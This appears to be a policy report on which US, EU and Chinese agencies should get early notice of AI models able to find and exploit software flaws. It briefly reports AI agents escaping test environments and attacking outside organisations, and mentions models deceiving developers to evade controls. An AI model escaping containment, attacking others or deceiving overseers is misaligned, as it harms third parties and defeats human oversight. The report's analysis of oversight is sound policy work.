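An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat tells the other participating agencies, and any of them can claim an interest. A board with members from the intelligence, defence, law enforcement and civilian agencies then discusses the case. It considers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, and how likely someone else is to find the flaw. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, police work or military operations, and the effects on American companies and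 allies.

If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the maker and coordinated disclosure begins. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it has to review the case every year. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* describes the process as transparent by design and generally favourable to disclosure. The criteria are public, but the discussions are secret, and under the charter, agreements with foreign or private partners can restrict what the government discloses. Outsiders therefore largely have to trust that the process favours disclosure.

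Under the charter, NSA should submit any unknown flaw it finds with a model such as Mythos. But the process handles one flaw at a time and was not designed for deciding who should have a tool that finds thousands of them.

### How far the comparison with AI models goes

The case for early notice of software flaws also applies well to AI models, because an agency with time to prepare can avoid a scramble like the one in January 2018. News of Mythos leaked 12 days before Anthropic announced it, so a briefing scheduled for the final week would have come too late, as Intel's did.

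A leak from a briefing about a model matters less than a leaked report about a flaw. Someone who learns the details of a flaw has most of what they need for an attack, but someone who learns that a model is good at hacking still can't use it. The risk of leaks, Intel's main reason for silence, is therefore a poor reason for an AI developer to avoid telling officials what its model can do, though it is still a good reason to be careful with the unpatched flaws the model has found and with access to the model itself.

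The comparison is weakest on repair. An embargo on a flaw ends when the maker issues a patch, which protects every machine that installs it. No patch can protect all software from a model that finds new flaws, so withholding the model only gives defenders more time.

The companies' interests also differ. The maker of a flawed product usually wants a longer embargo, so Project Zero sets a deadline. An AI developer usually wants to release sooner, because it loses sales while it waits. No outside researcher sets its release date, so any pressure to wait has to come from the developer's own rules or from a government.

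A capable model also creates a lot of ordinary disclosure work. CERT/CC handled tens of thousands of cases in 30 years, while Mythos Preview, by Anthropic's count, had already found thousands of serious flaws when it was announced. Flaws in shared components require coordination among multiple companies, a problem Manion called unsolved. An agency that learns of a model early could use the time to help with this work, which would probably help defenders more than a longer briefing.

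## Laws that require notice or approval: the EU, China and the United States

The European Union, China and three American states have laws that require some developers to report on their models around the time of release. China's internet regulator can stop a chatbot from opening to the public. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to keep a model off the market in urgent cases if the developer appears to have broken the law. The American states can collect reports and seek fines, but they cannot delay a launch. None of these laws requires a cyber-defence agency, such as CISA or its EU counterpart ENISA, to approve a model.

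### What developers must tell the EU

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the law initially sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) used in training. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing well ahead, so they can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold, according to Recital 112 of the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Commission can therefore learn of a model months before its release.

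The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so it need not mention hacking. The threshold also misses a smaller model that is very good at finding flaws. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but someone first has to notice what the model can do.

Officials learn more about the risks through the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act if they offer covered models in the EU, but they must demonstrate compliance in another way.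 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice and could improve safety if companies adopt it widely.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for two main documents from signatories. One is a framework that explains how the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The developer must finalize it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The developer then has five business days to show the unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework includes an estimate of when the developer will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its existing ones. A cyber agency could use that estimate to plan, but under the Code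 only the AI Office receives it.

The other document, the Model Report, covers the particular model. Signatories must always assess "cyber offence", which includes automatically finding flaws and generating exploits. The report must include all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, any available reports from outside evaluators, and the developer's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. That is far more than CISA is known to have received about Claude Mythos Preview in April.

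The Model Report may come too late to affect a launch. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, and a developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it promptly sends an interim report. The interim report has to justify the release but need not include the full test results. Developers may also redact whatever their own national security laws require. NSA's benchmark is classified, so an American company might have to leave its model's score out of its report to Brussels.

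Under the Code, the developer decides whether to release a model. It may do so only if it judges the risks acceptable by the criteria in its own framework, but it does not have to wait for the AI Office to agree. Signatories must also report serious incidents throughout a model's life, within two days if the model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

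### The Commission's powers to test and stop a model

The Commission's enforcement powers over these developers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law-firm publication, the Commission can demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

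The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer turn off logging, so that it cannot watch the test. CAISI and UK AISI can get these terms only by agreement. But the Commission has few people to do the testing, and they have to cover other risks besides hacking. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 staff, and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety.

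The European Commission's most important power over a release comes from Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which lets it request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine under Article 101.

In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. The implementing regulation, adopted in July 2026, allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The Commission also needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the developer appears at first sight to have broken the law. It would have to show, for instance, that the developer had assessed the risk badly or protected the model too weakly, because a model's hacking ability is not in itself an infringement.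 The US Commerce Department did not need to find an infringement when it restricted Claude Fable 5.

A developer might also challenge the interim power itself. The Commission based the regulation on two articles of the Act, on evaluations and fines, while Article 93 mentions only requests. No court is known to have considered this question.

ENISA and the national cyber agencies have no formal role in the notice, the framework or the Model Report. Under the Code, incident reports go to the AI Office and, "as applicable", to competent national authorities, which may not include a country's cyber agency. ENISA receives reports of exploited software flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act. Agence Europe reports that ENISA supports the Commission's cybersecurity unit and that Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos. Anthropic made the offer voluntarily, since the Commission could not yet demand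 access to models. When the European Commission (2026) presented an action plan on cybersecurity and AI on 7 July 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the EU should "harness and focus existing capabilities", which does not suggest that ENISA will gain a new power over releases.

### The Commission's first questions

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model after release. A company that does not answer can expect a second request and then a fine. None of the reported questions covered how well a particular model could hack.

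Accounts differ on how many companies received the questions. Euractiv reported that more than 30 were asked about copyright. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) cites the Commission as saying that more than 30 received requests about safety and copyright combined. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*, Virkkunen said about 10 were asked about safety and about 20 about copyright, which roughly fits the Commission's total. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

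The Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations. On 6 November it asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that developers sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. If she is right, companies that try to comply with a legal duty to report incidents will still miss some.

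It is unclear whether the Act covers such incidents. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that lawyers disputed the law's reach. The Act exempts some research, and the models were still in testing when they attacked. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information.

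In October Virkkunen said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, though she suspected that some of these warnings were marketing (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra a month earlier, after rating it Critical for cyber risk. The Commission is not publicly known to have asked OpenAI to restrict the model.

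### China's filing before a public service opens

Of the three systems, China's is the closest to licensing. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued with six other bodies, apply to generative AI services for the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. In practice this covers most public chatbots, and a provider cannot properly launch one until the CAC accepts its filing. These requirements do not depend on how much computing power was used to train the model.

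The provider applies through the CAC's provincial office and submits a self-assessment report, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials can also try the model themselves. The process often takes months, so the CAC usually has a good deal of material well before launch. After launch, it can order a provider to suspend the service, and it can have a non-compliant foreign service blocked in China.

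*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from 2024, shows what the assessment covers. It lists 31 risks, mostly illegal or politically unacceptable content, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights. The provider needs at least 2,000 test questions, and the model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that call for refusal. A national standard with similar contents followed in 2025.

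The 2024 document mentions the danger that people will use a model to write malicious software, but it sets no test of hacking ability. A model that can find zero-days could pass without anyone measuring this. The published requirements are mostly about the model's output to users. However, the CAC also coordinates national cybersecurity policy, so its officials may ask about hacking in private. If they do, China has something close to a cyber agency approving releases.

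China's filing rules cover services offered to the Chinese public, so they do not clearly apply to a developer that only publishes a model's weights. Companies such as Moonshot AI also run chatbots and have to file for those, and anyone in China who builds a public chatbot on downloaded weights has duties of their own. But the filing requirement controls who may run a public service and does little to stop someone from downloading a model and using it privately to attack a network. The Measures also exempt companies and research bodies that do not offer the technology to the public, so a developer could probably give a cyber-capable model to selected security firms without filing first.

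### The revoked federal rule and the state laws

The United States had a federal reporting duty for a little over a year. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of adversarial tests. The order's definition of a dangerous model explicitly covered models that could automatically find and exploit software flaws. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final.

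The 2023 order gave officials test results but not access to the model, and it gave no agency the power to stop a release. Trump's order of June 2026 offers officials access to the model, but developers choose whether to participate. Officials would have learned more under the two orders combined than under either alone.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework. By the day they deploy each new model, they must also publish a report on it that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Developers must report critical safety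 incidents to the office, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only part of the danger from hacking. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a person directs may fall outside the definition. The Hugging Face breach might not have been reportable, because it caused no known deaths or losses on that scale, although a model deceiving its developer to evade controls can also count as an incident in some circumstances. Under the EU Code, a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable even if no one is hurt.

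California's cyber centre, Cal-CSIC, is part of the office that receives these reports. SB 53 therefore comes closer than the other state laws to informing a cyber agency, but it gives the centre no say over a model's release. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law, though it allows only 72 hours for incident reports. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They later agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul to drop that ban, which would have been the only direct limit on releases in any of the three state laws. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits as well as publication and incident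 reporting. An auditor can find that a company is not following its own safety rules, but neither the auditor nor the state approves each model.

### One model, three launches

Suppose a developer plans to launch a chatbot in the EU, China and the United States on 1 March 2027. Launching in all three is a simplification, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. The chatbot's model can find unknown flaws in browsers and build working exploits for them. Suppose also that the developer has signed the EU Code, its revenue is well over $500 million, and Illinois's law already applies.

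On 1 September 2026 the developer finalizes a plan to train a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. It must notify the European Commission by 15 September. If it notifies the Commission on 15 September and has no framework yet, it must finalize one by 13 October and show it to the AI Office by 20 October. Its Model Report is due on 1 March but could arrive as late as 22 March. The table shows what each authority would have by law on 28 February, the day before launch.

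| Authority | What it has on 28 February | Can it stop the launch? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | The September notice and the developer's framework, but perhaps no test results | Yes, if the case is urgent and the developer appears to have broken the Act |
| ENISA and national cyber agencies | Nothing about the model | No |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | The assessment report, the test questions and a chance to try the chatbot | Yes, by not completing the filing |
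| California's Office of Emergency Services | A summary of risks from internal use, up to about three months old | No |
| New York and Illinois officials | Information about the company and its safety rules, but no required test of this model | No |
| CISA, NSA and CAISI | Nothing, unless the developer volunteers it | No |

The Commission would have known about the model for more than five months but might still not know that it can attack browsers. It could find out by demanding information or access, though the notice alone would give it little reason to single out this model. Of the agencies, the CAC would have examined the chatbot itself most closely, but mainly to check its answers to forbidden questions. If the model had found flaws in the developer's own products, China's 48-hour rule would have required the developer to report them to another ministry, but the report might not reveal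 that the model had found them.

In the United States, a developer that joined the voluntary framework could have given NSA the model weeks earlier. Otherwise, every federal agency might first learn of the model from the public report that California's law requires on 1 March. The Commerce Department might then try to restrict foreign access with an export-control letter, as it did with Fable, but customers could already be using the model by then.

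## Which agency should have the role: CISA, NSA or the Commerce Department

No US law makes an agency responsible for preparing for a cyber-capable model before its release. In 2026, three bodies shared the work. NSA's director decided which models the voluntary framework covered, CISA had to help defenders prepare, and the Commerce Department tested models and, in June, restricted two of them. None of the three is strong in every area the role requires.

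| | CISA | NSA | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Good at defending networks, but short of AI specialists | Very good at finding and exploiting flaws | CAISI measures models well but is small |
| Ties to those who must patch | The closest, though weaker since 2025 | Mainly military and intelligence systems | Mainly AI developers |
| Legal power | Can order civilian agencies to patch | Can label a model, with no duty attached | Can restrict foreign access to a model |
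| Independence | No confirmed director and little White House support | Part of the Defense Department | One secretary over both tests and restrictions |
| Conflict of interest | Small | Large, because it also uses flaws to attack | Moderate, because the department promotes American business |

### What CISA can do with early notice

CISA's strongest tool is the binding directive. On 10 June, it issued one telling civilian agencies to rank flaws by risk. Agencies must fix a flaw within three days if the affected system is exposed, attackers are already exploiting the flaw, they can automate the attack, and it gives them full control (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). Agencies had 180 days, until about 7 December, to meet the new deadlines. CISA had previously told agencies to apply every patch as quickly as they could, according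 to its acting director, Nick Andersen (Federal News Network, 2026, *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD*).

A flaw a model has just found would not normally meet the second condition, because nobody is exploiting it yet. CISA would have to issue a separate order to require agencies to act on a developer's private warning. It could still use the notice to make them clear their backlog of known flaws and take exposed systems off the internet.

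Outside the civilian agencies, CISA can only advise. It "strongly encourages" others to adopt similar practices, Andersen said in a statement quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy. It also publishes alerts and passes information between large technology companies and the operators of water, power and transport systems.

Those contacts matter because hurried patching can also do damage. In the autumn, outages hit banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, attributes them to patches for flaws that AI had found. An agency that hears from operators every day can tell other operators when a patch is breaking certain systems or can safely wait. Jake Braun, a former White House deputy cyber director, told Axios that meetings with industry are usually a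 waste of time unless agency staff follow up and talk to operators about how the problems would appear in practice.

CISA's contacts with outside organisations have weakened, however. CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* reported in February 2026 that the agency had effectively closed the division that worked with businesses, foreign governments and state and local authorities. Organisations that used to call CISA were turning to industry alliances and consultants. That month, an information-sharing centre for AI security that the White House had ordered in 2025 was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

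### CISA's staff and budget

Roughly 1,000 people left CISA in the first months of President Trump's second term. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that the White House's fiscal 2026 budget would have cut the agency from 3,732 positions to 2,649. The fiscal 2027 budget proposed further cuts of up to $707 million and 766 positions, according to Axios.

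Some of the people who left CISA had skills directly relevant to AI models. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that they included members of the agency's red teams, who simulate attacks to find weaknesses. Many of CISA's experts on AI security also left, according to Cybersecurity Dive. An agency without these people can pass on a warning about a model but would struggle to check it.

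The government shutdown in the spring temporarily made things worse. In late March, about two weeks before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Andersen told Congress that 60 per cent of the workforce was on furlough (Semafor's *Hackers hit Patel email while cyber defenses weakened by shutdown*).

The administration then changed course. In June, CISA was working on a plan to hire 329 people for critical roles, and the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said the agency probably needed about 600 more staff and might take a year to find them. By September, about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearance. On 25 November, the White House said that CISA had added more than 200 people, expected more than 400 others in the coming months and had been exempted from the usual hiring limits. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports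 that, according to a congressional hearing six days earlier, CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. If that count already included the 200 recruits, CISA would still be nearly 600 people short of its January 2025 size after hiring the other 400.

CISA has also had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. His first nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew. On 19 November, senators questioned the second, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, about proposed cuts to the agency's budget and staff, even as the administration was hiring hundreds of people for it. LoSapio's confirmation faced obstacles.

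In October CISA announced a yearlong review of its services, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In November House Republicans introduced four bills that would give CISA more to do, including running a pilot programme to bring in AI specialists from universities, companies and national laboratories. Executive Gov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that another of the bills would set up a board at CISA to investigate major incidents, including attacks that use AI. The board would have no power to regulate.

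The best argument for giving CISA the role is that it has almost no use for a flaw except to get it repaired. Its main weakness, a shortage of analysts, is also easier to fix than NSA's, which is a conflict of interest. But some experts doubted that CISA protected critical infrastructure well even before the cuts, and hiring people who can judge a new model will take months. James Lewis, a former US cyber diplomat, told Axios in May that a secondary role for CISA was "probably the best that we can expect now".

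### NSA's skill and its conflict of interest

NSA's staff find and exploit flaws in foreign systems, so they are better placed than CISA to judge whether a model's exploit would work against a defended network. NSA also has secure facilities for handling the classified benchmark and lists of unpatched flaws. It publishes defensive advice too. In May 2026, its Artificial Intelligence Security Center released guidance on a widely used protocol for connecting AI models to other software. The agency avoided the deepest staff cuts, but the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says that a political purge of its leaders in 2025 could make it harder for NSA to coordinate the new testing.

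NSA is a difficult choice because it also benefits when flaws stay open. It first ran Mythos on its own systems and then began looking for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. DiMolfetta relays an August New York Times report that the agency was testing the defences of US military networks and how well the model could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

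The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* summarises a Financial Times report as saying that NSA uses Mythos for offensive operations and that Anthropic has placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency. According to TechRepublic, the same report says that NSA had begun to explore such use, and it is unclear whether NSA has used Mythos in a live operation. All of these accounts rest on unnamed sources. On this evidence, NSA is very likely studying Mythos as a means of attack, but it is less certain that the agency has used it to break into a network.

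Suppose NSA receives a covered model on 1 September and the trusted partners receive it on 1 October. During September, NSA finds a flaw in a router that a foreign ministry uses. Once the router's maker has the model, it will probably find and fix the flaw. NSA's hackers would therefore benefit if the maker got the model later or not at all. Yet NSA's director decides whether the model is covered, and the government helps choose the partners. The government's process for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret does not cover the list of partners.

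NSA also has reasons to want the router repaired, because an American military network may use the same product and a rival state may find the flaw with its own model. There is no public evidence that NSA has delayed a partner's access, but outsiders could not easily tell if it had. The agency's leadership does little to reassure them, because its head, General Joshua Rudd, also heads US Cyber Command, which carries out military operations in cyberspace.

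NSA is also a customer of the developers it is supposed to assess. A June 2026 directive required intelligence and defence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay. This gives NSA a reason to label many models as covered, since the label can lead to early access, and to stay on good terms with the developers.

### The supply-chain-risk dispute and access

The Defense Department, NSA's parent, spent most of 2026 in a dispute with Anthropic, one of those developers. The department had demanded that Anthropic allow its Claude models to be used for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or the development of autonomous weapons. In February the department moved to cut Anthropic off and make its suppliers do the same, on the grounds that the company was a supply-chain risk.

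In April, two sources told Axios that NSA was using Mythos Preview anyway, and one said that other parts of the Defense Department were too. At the time, the department was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. A federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action and, according to the Brennan Center, concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. The dispute was still unresolved in late August, when NSA was working with Anthropic under special exceptions.

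Those exceptions did not protect NSA when Commerce restricted Mythos 5 in June, and parts of the agency temporarily lost access to the model. CISA, which has less influence and no reported exception, waited about nine weeks for Mythos Preview. In both cases, a decision made elsewhere in the government determined which defenders could use the model. Any agency that takes on the role would need a right to access that continues during disputes between its superiors and the developer.

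The dispute also gives developers a reason to distrust NSA as a judge. If a company that is suing the Defense Department joins the voluntary framework, NSA, which is part of that department, will apply a secret test to the company's unreleased model. The company cannot check whether NSA applies the test fairly.

### Commerce as tester and enforcer

CAISI's job is to measure models. It does not break into networks, so it has no software flaws to keep secret for that purpose. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* describes it as the government's main point of contact for the AI industry. The article quotes CAISI's then director, Chris Fall, calling "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding what the models mean for national security. Developers already have agreements with the center and know its staff. This makes it the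 natural place for testing, although it is far smaller than its British counterpart.

The Commerce Department's other advantage is that its export-control bureau has the legal power to restrict foreign access to a model, which neither CISA nor NSA has. The department also houses the office that tests models, so a worrying result could reach the bureau within hours.

This did not work as it should have in June, when, as the Brennan Center points out, the bureau restricted Anthropic's models before the government could have started the classified testing. Having both bodies under one secretary may also put pressure on CAISI. If its testers found that a restricted model was no more dangerous than competing models, they would contradict the secretary who restricted it and controls their budget.

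CAISI may not be independent of the White House either. When Senator Ted Budd asked about the reported ban on its publications, he wrote to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser rather than the Commerce secretary, evidently because he believed they could settle the matter (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The Commerce Department also promotes American business abroad, which could make it slow to restrict a profitable model, though its treatment of Fable suggests that other motives can easily outweigh this commercial one.

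Commerce is weakest at reaching the people who must patch. NIST's security standards are widely used, but CAISI has no network of contacts in hospitals and water companies. If it learned that a model could break a common type of industrial controller, it would have to ask CISA to warn the operators.

### The White House task force

In October the White House gave part of the coordinating work to a new group, the Super Intelligence Force. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) lists its four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and its duties include coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure providers. According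 to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it had 120 days to report on AI's risks and the federal role, so the report is due around 1 February 2027.

Working with infrastructure providers is CISA's job, but none of the White House AI task force's four leaders comes from CISA. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted the agency's absence the day after the announcement. Four weeks later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the group. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) expected that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with operators on AI security. CISA may still be helping in private.

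By May, CISA already had little influence over the response to Mythos. Suzanne Spaulding, who led the office that became CISA, told Axios that month that the agency should help to develop the plan and not wait for "marching orders". Michael Daniel, President Obama's cyber coordinator, said CISA would normally tell policymakers how threats were changing and how industry was responding, but that it no longer had the staff to do so. A task force led by officials from intelligence, defence, consumer protection and personnel would have to get that information from someone else.

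CISA kept some of its role in advising developers. On 16 October, it joined NSA and the Commerce Department's renamed center in publishing voluntary guidance on securing test environments, using independent testers and deciding when to shut a test down (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

The White House reorganised again in November, removing the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and choosing Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to succeed him. Accounts differ on who is running the office while she awaits Senate confirmation. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* says Davies is running it, while Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) says Clayton is filling in. If Townhall is right, Clayton, who heads the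 intelligence community, is leading both the AI task force and the office that coordinates civilian cyber policy.

On 25 November the White House also announced that it would move its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. ONCD will join the new structure, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, but the White House gave no completion date. A developer with a dangerous new model in December 2026 would therefore have to work out which of several changing offices to call.

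### One agency to test, one to warn and one to decide

The government could also divide the role. CAISI would lead the tests and use NSA specialists and facilities for the classified parts, as its agreements with developers already allow. CISA would receive the results and enough detail about unpatched flaws to warn operators and prepare directives. A third body would decide whether to ask for a delay or use a legal power.

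The main advantage of dividing the role is that it limits the effect of each agency's conflict of interest. NSA could not keep a dangerous result to itself if CAISI had run the test with it and CISA had seen the outcome. CAISI's testers would not have to defend a decision to restrict a model, and CISA could issue a warning without first deciding whether the developer had done anything wrong.

Dividing the work also has drawbacks. More people would know about unpatched flaws, every handover would use up some of the 30 days, and each agency could blame another if something went wrong. The government has already divided the warning function in a confusing way. *White House Unveils Gold Eagle Cybersecurity Initiative* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the White House developed the Gold Eagle clearinghouse with the Treasury, CISA, the Defense Department and companies, although identifying and warning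 about exploitable flaws had been central to CISA's work. The June order had assigned the Treasury to form the clearinghouse. The Treasury knows the banks well, but the Brennan Center argues that the department lacks the expertise to lead a government-wide response.

A joint statement of 2 December is the nearest recent example of agencies sharing this work. American developers had told the government about discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography in current use. ONCD, NSA and CISA assessed the findings with the companies and concluded that they posed no immediate and widespread threat. But The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the statement did not identify the affected cryptography or set a timetable for replacing it. A bank could learn from the statement that upgrading was urgent but not which system to upgrade first. The agencies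 may have had good reason to withhold the details, but NSA has an interest in reading other countries' encrypted messages, so a published assessment from a body without that interest would have been more convincing.

Decision-making is the hardest part of the role to assign. Commerce has legal power only over foreign access. The White House can settle disputes between agencies, but in June its officials were the most frustrated with Anthropic. In the Fable case, the officials who restricted the model did not have to consult CAISI's results first. Dividing the role would require at least a rule that whichever body makes the decision must consult those results beforehand.

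Based on the evidence from 2026, CISA should be responsible for warning operators, and it should receive the model or the test results at the same time as NSA. NSA should help with testing but should not control who else gets early access. The case for CISA would weaken if its new recruits did not include people who can evaluate a model, because it would then have to rely on NSA's assessment of the danger.

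## Whether the role should be formal: arguments and designs

American developers have mostly shown officials their models because they chose to, or because refusing looked risky. Under a formal role, a law would name the responsible agency, set developers' obligations to it and limit its powers. Those powers could range from a right to advance notice to a veto over releases. Anthropic and OpenAI both want Congress to pass mandatory rules but disagree about the veto, and the White House has refused to license models at all.

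### The case for a law

A new model can help attackers exploit flaws faster than the owners of systems can patch them. In a letter of 17 November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote that AI had uncovered decades-old flaws in PHP, software that millions of websites use, in October, and that governments and companies took sites offline to patch them (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). They added that organisations can need weeks or months to test and install patches across connected systems. An agency that knew a model was coming could get them started earlier.

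But flaws can surface at any time, and the letter does not connect the PHP discoveries with the release of a new model. Some new models also add little capability, as when Irregular found GPT-5.6 Sol about as good at hacking as the model before it. The argument from timing therefore supports a role only for models that add a lot of capability, so someone would first have to measure how much each model adds.

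Developers also do not pay for most of the damage. A hospital that loses its network to an attacker was probably never the developer's customer, while each week the developer delays a release reduces its sales. One answer is to make developers liable, which would give them their own reason to wait. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, would preserve accountability for severe harms and give companies no blanket protection from lawsuits. In a commentary of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that the blueprint does not specify what level of care a company owes or who could sue. A lawsuit also comes too late to undo a catastrophe, and to win one the hospital would have to prove that the model had helped the attacker.

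Governments may know about threats that developers do not, such as a foreign state's presence inside a power company's network. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But the government's knowledge is useful only if it reaches the people who assess the model. Khan notes that the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements do not yet exist in usable form, and thinks creating them may be harder than gathering the intelligence. A law could order agencies to share what they know, but the order alone would not make the sharing work.

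Finally, companies and their customers cannot plan around informal decisions. Five Democratic senators made this argument in their August letter to the administration, writing that evaluating frontier models rigorously and predictably "requires a statutory framework", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Critics of licensing also call for a statute under civilian control in *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control. They expect companies to hold back new models if officials can restrict them without explanation.

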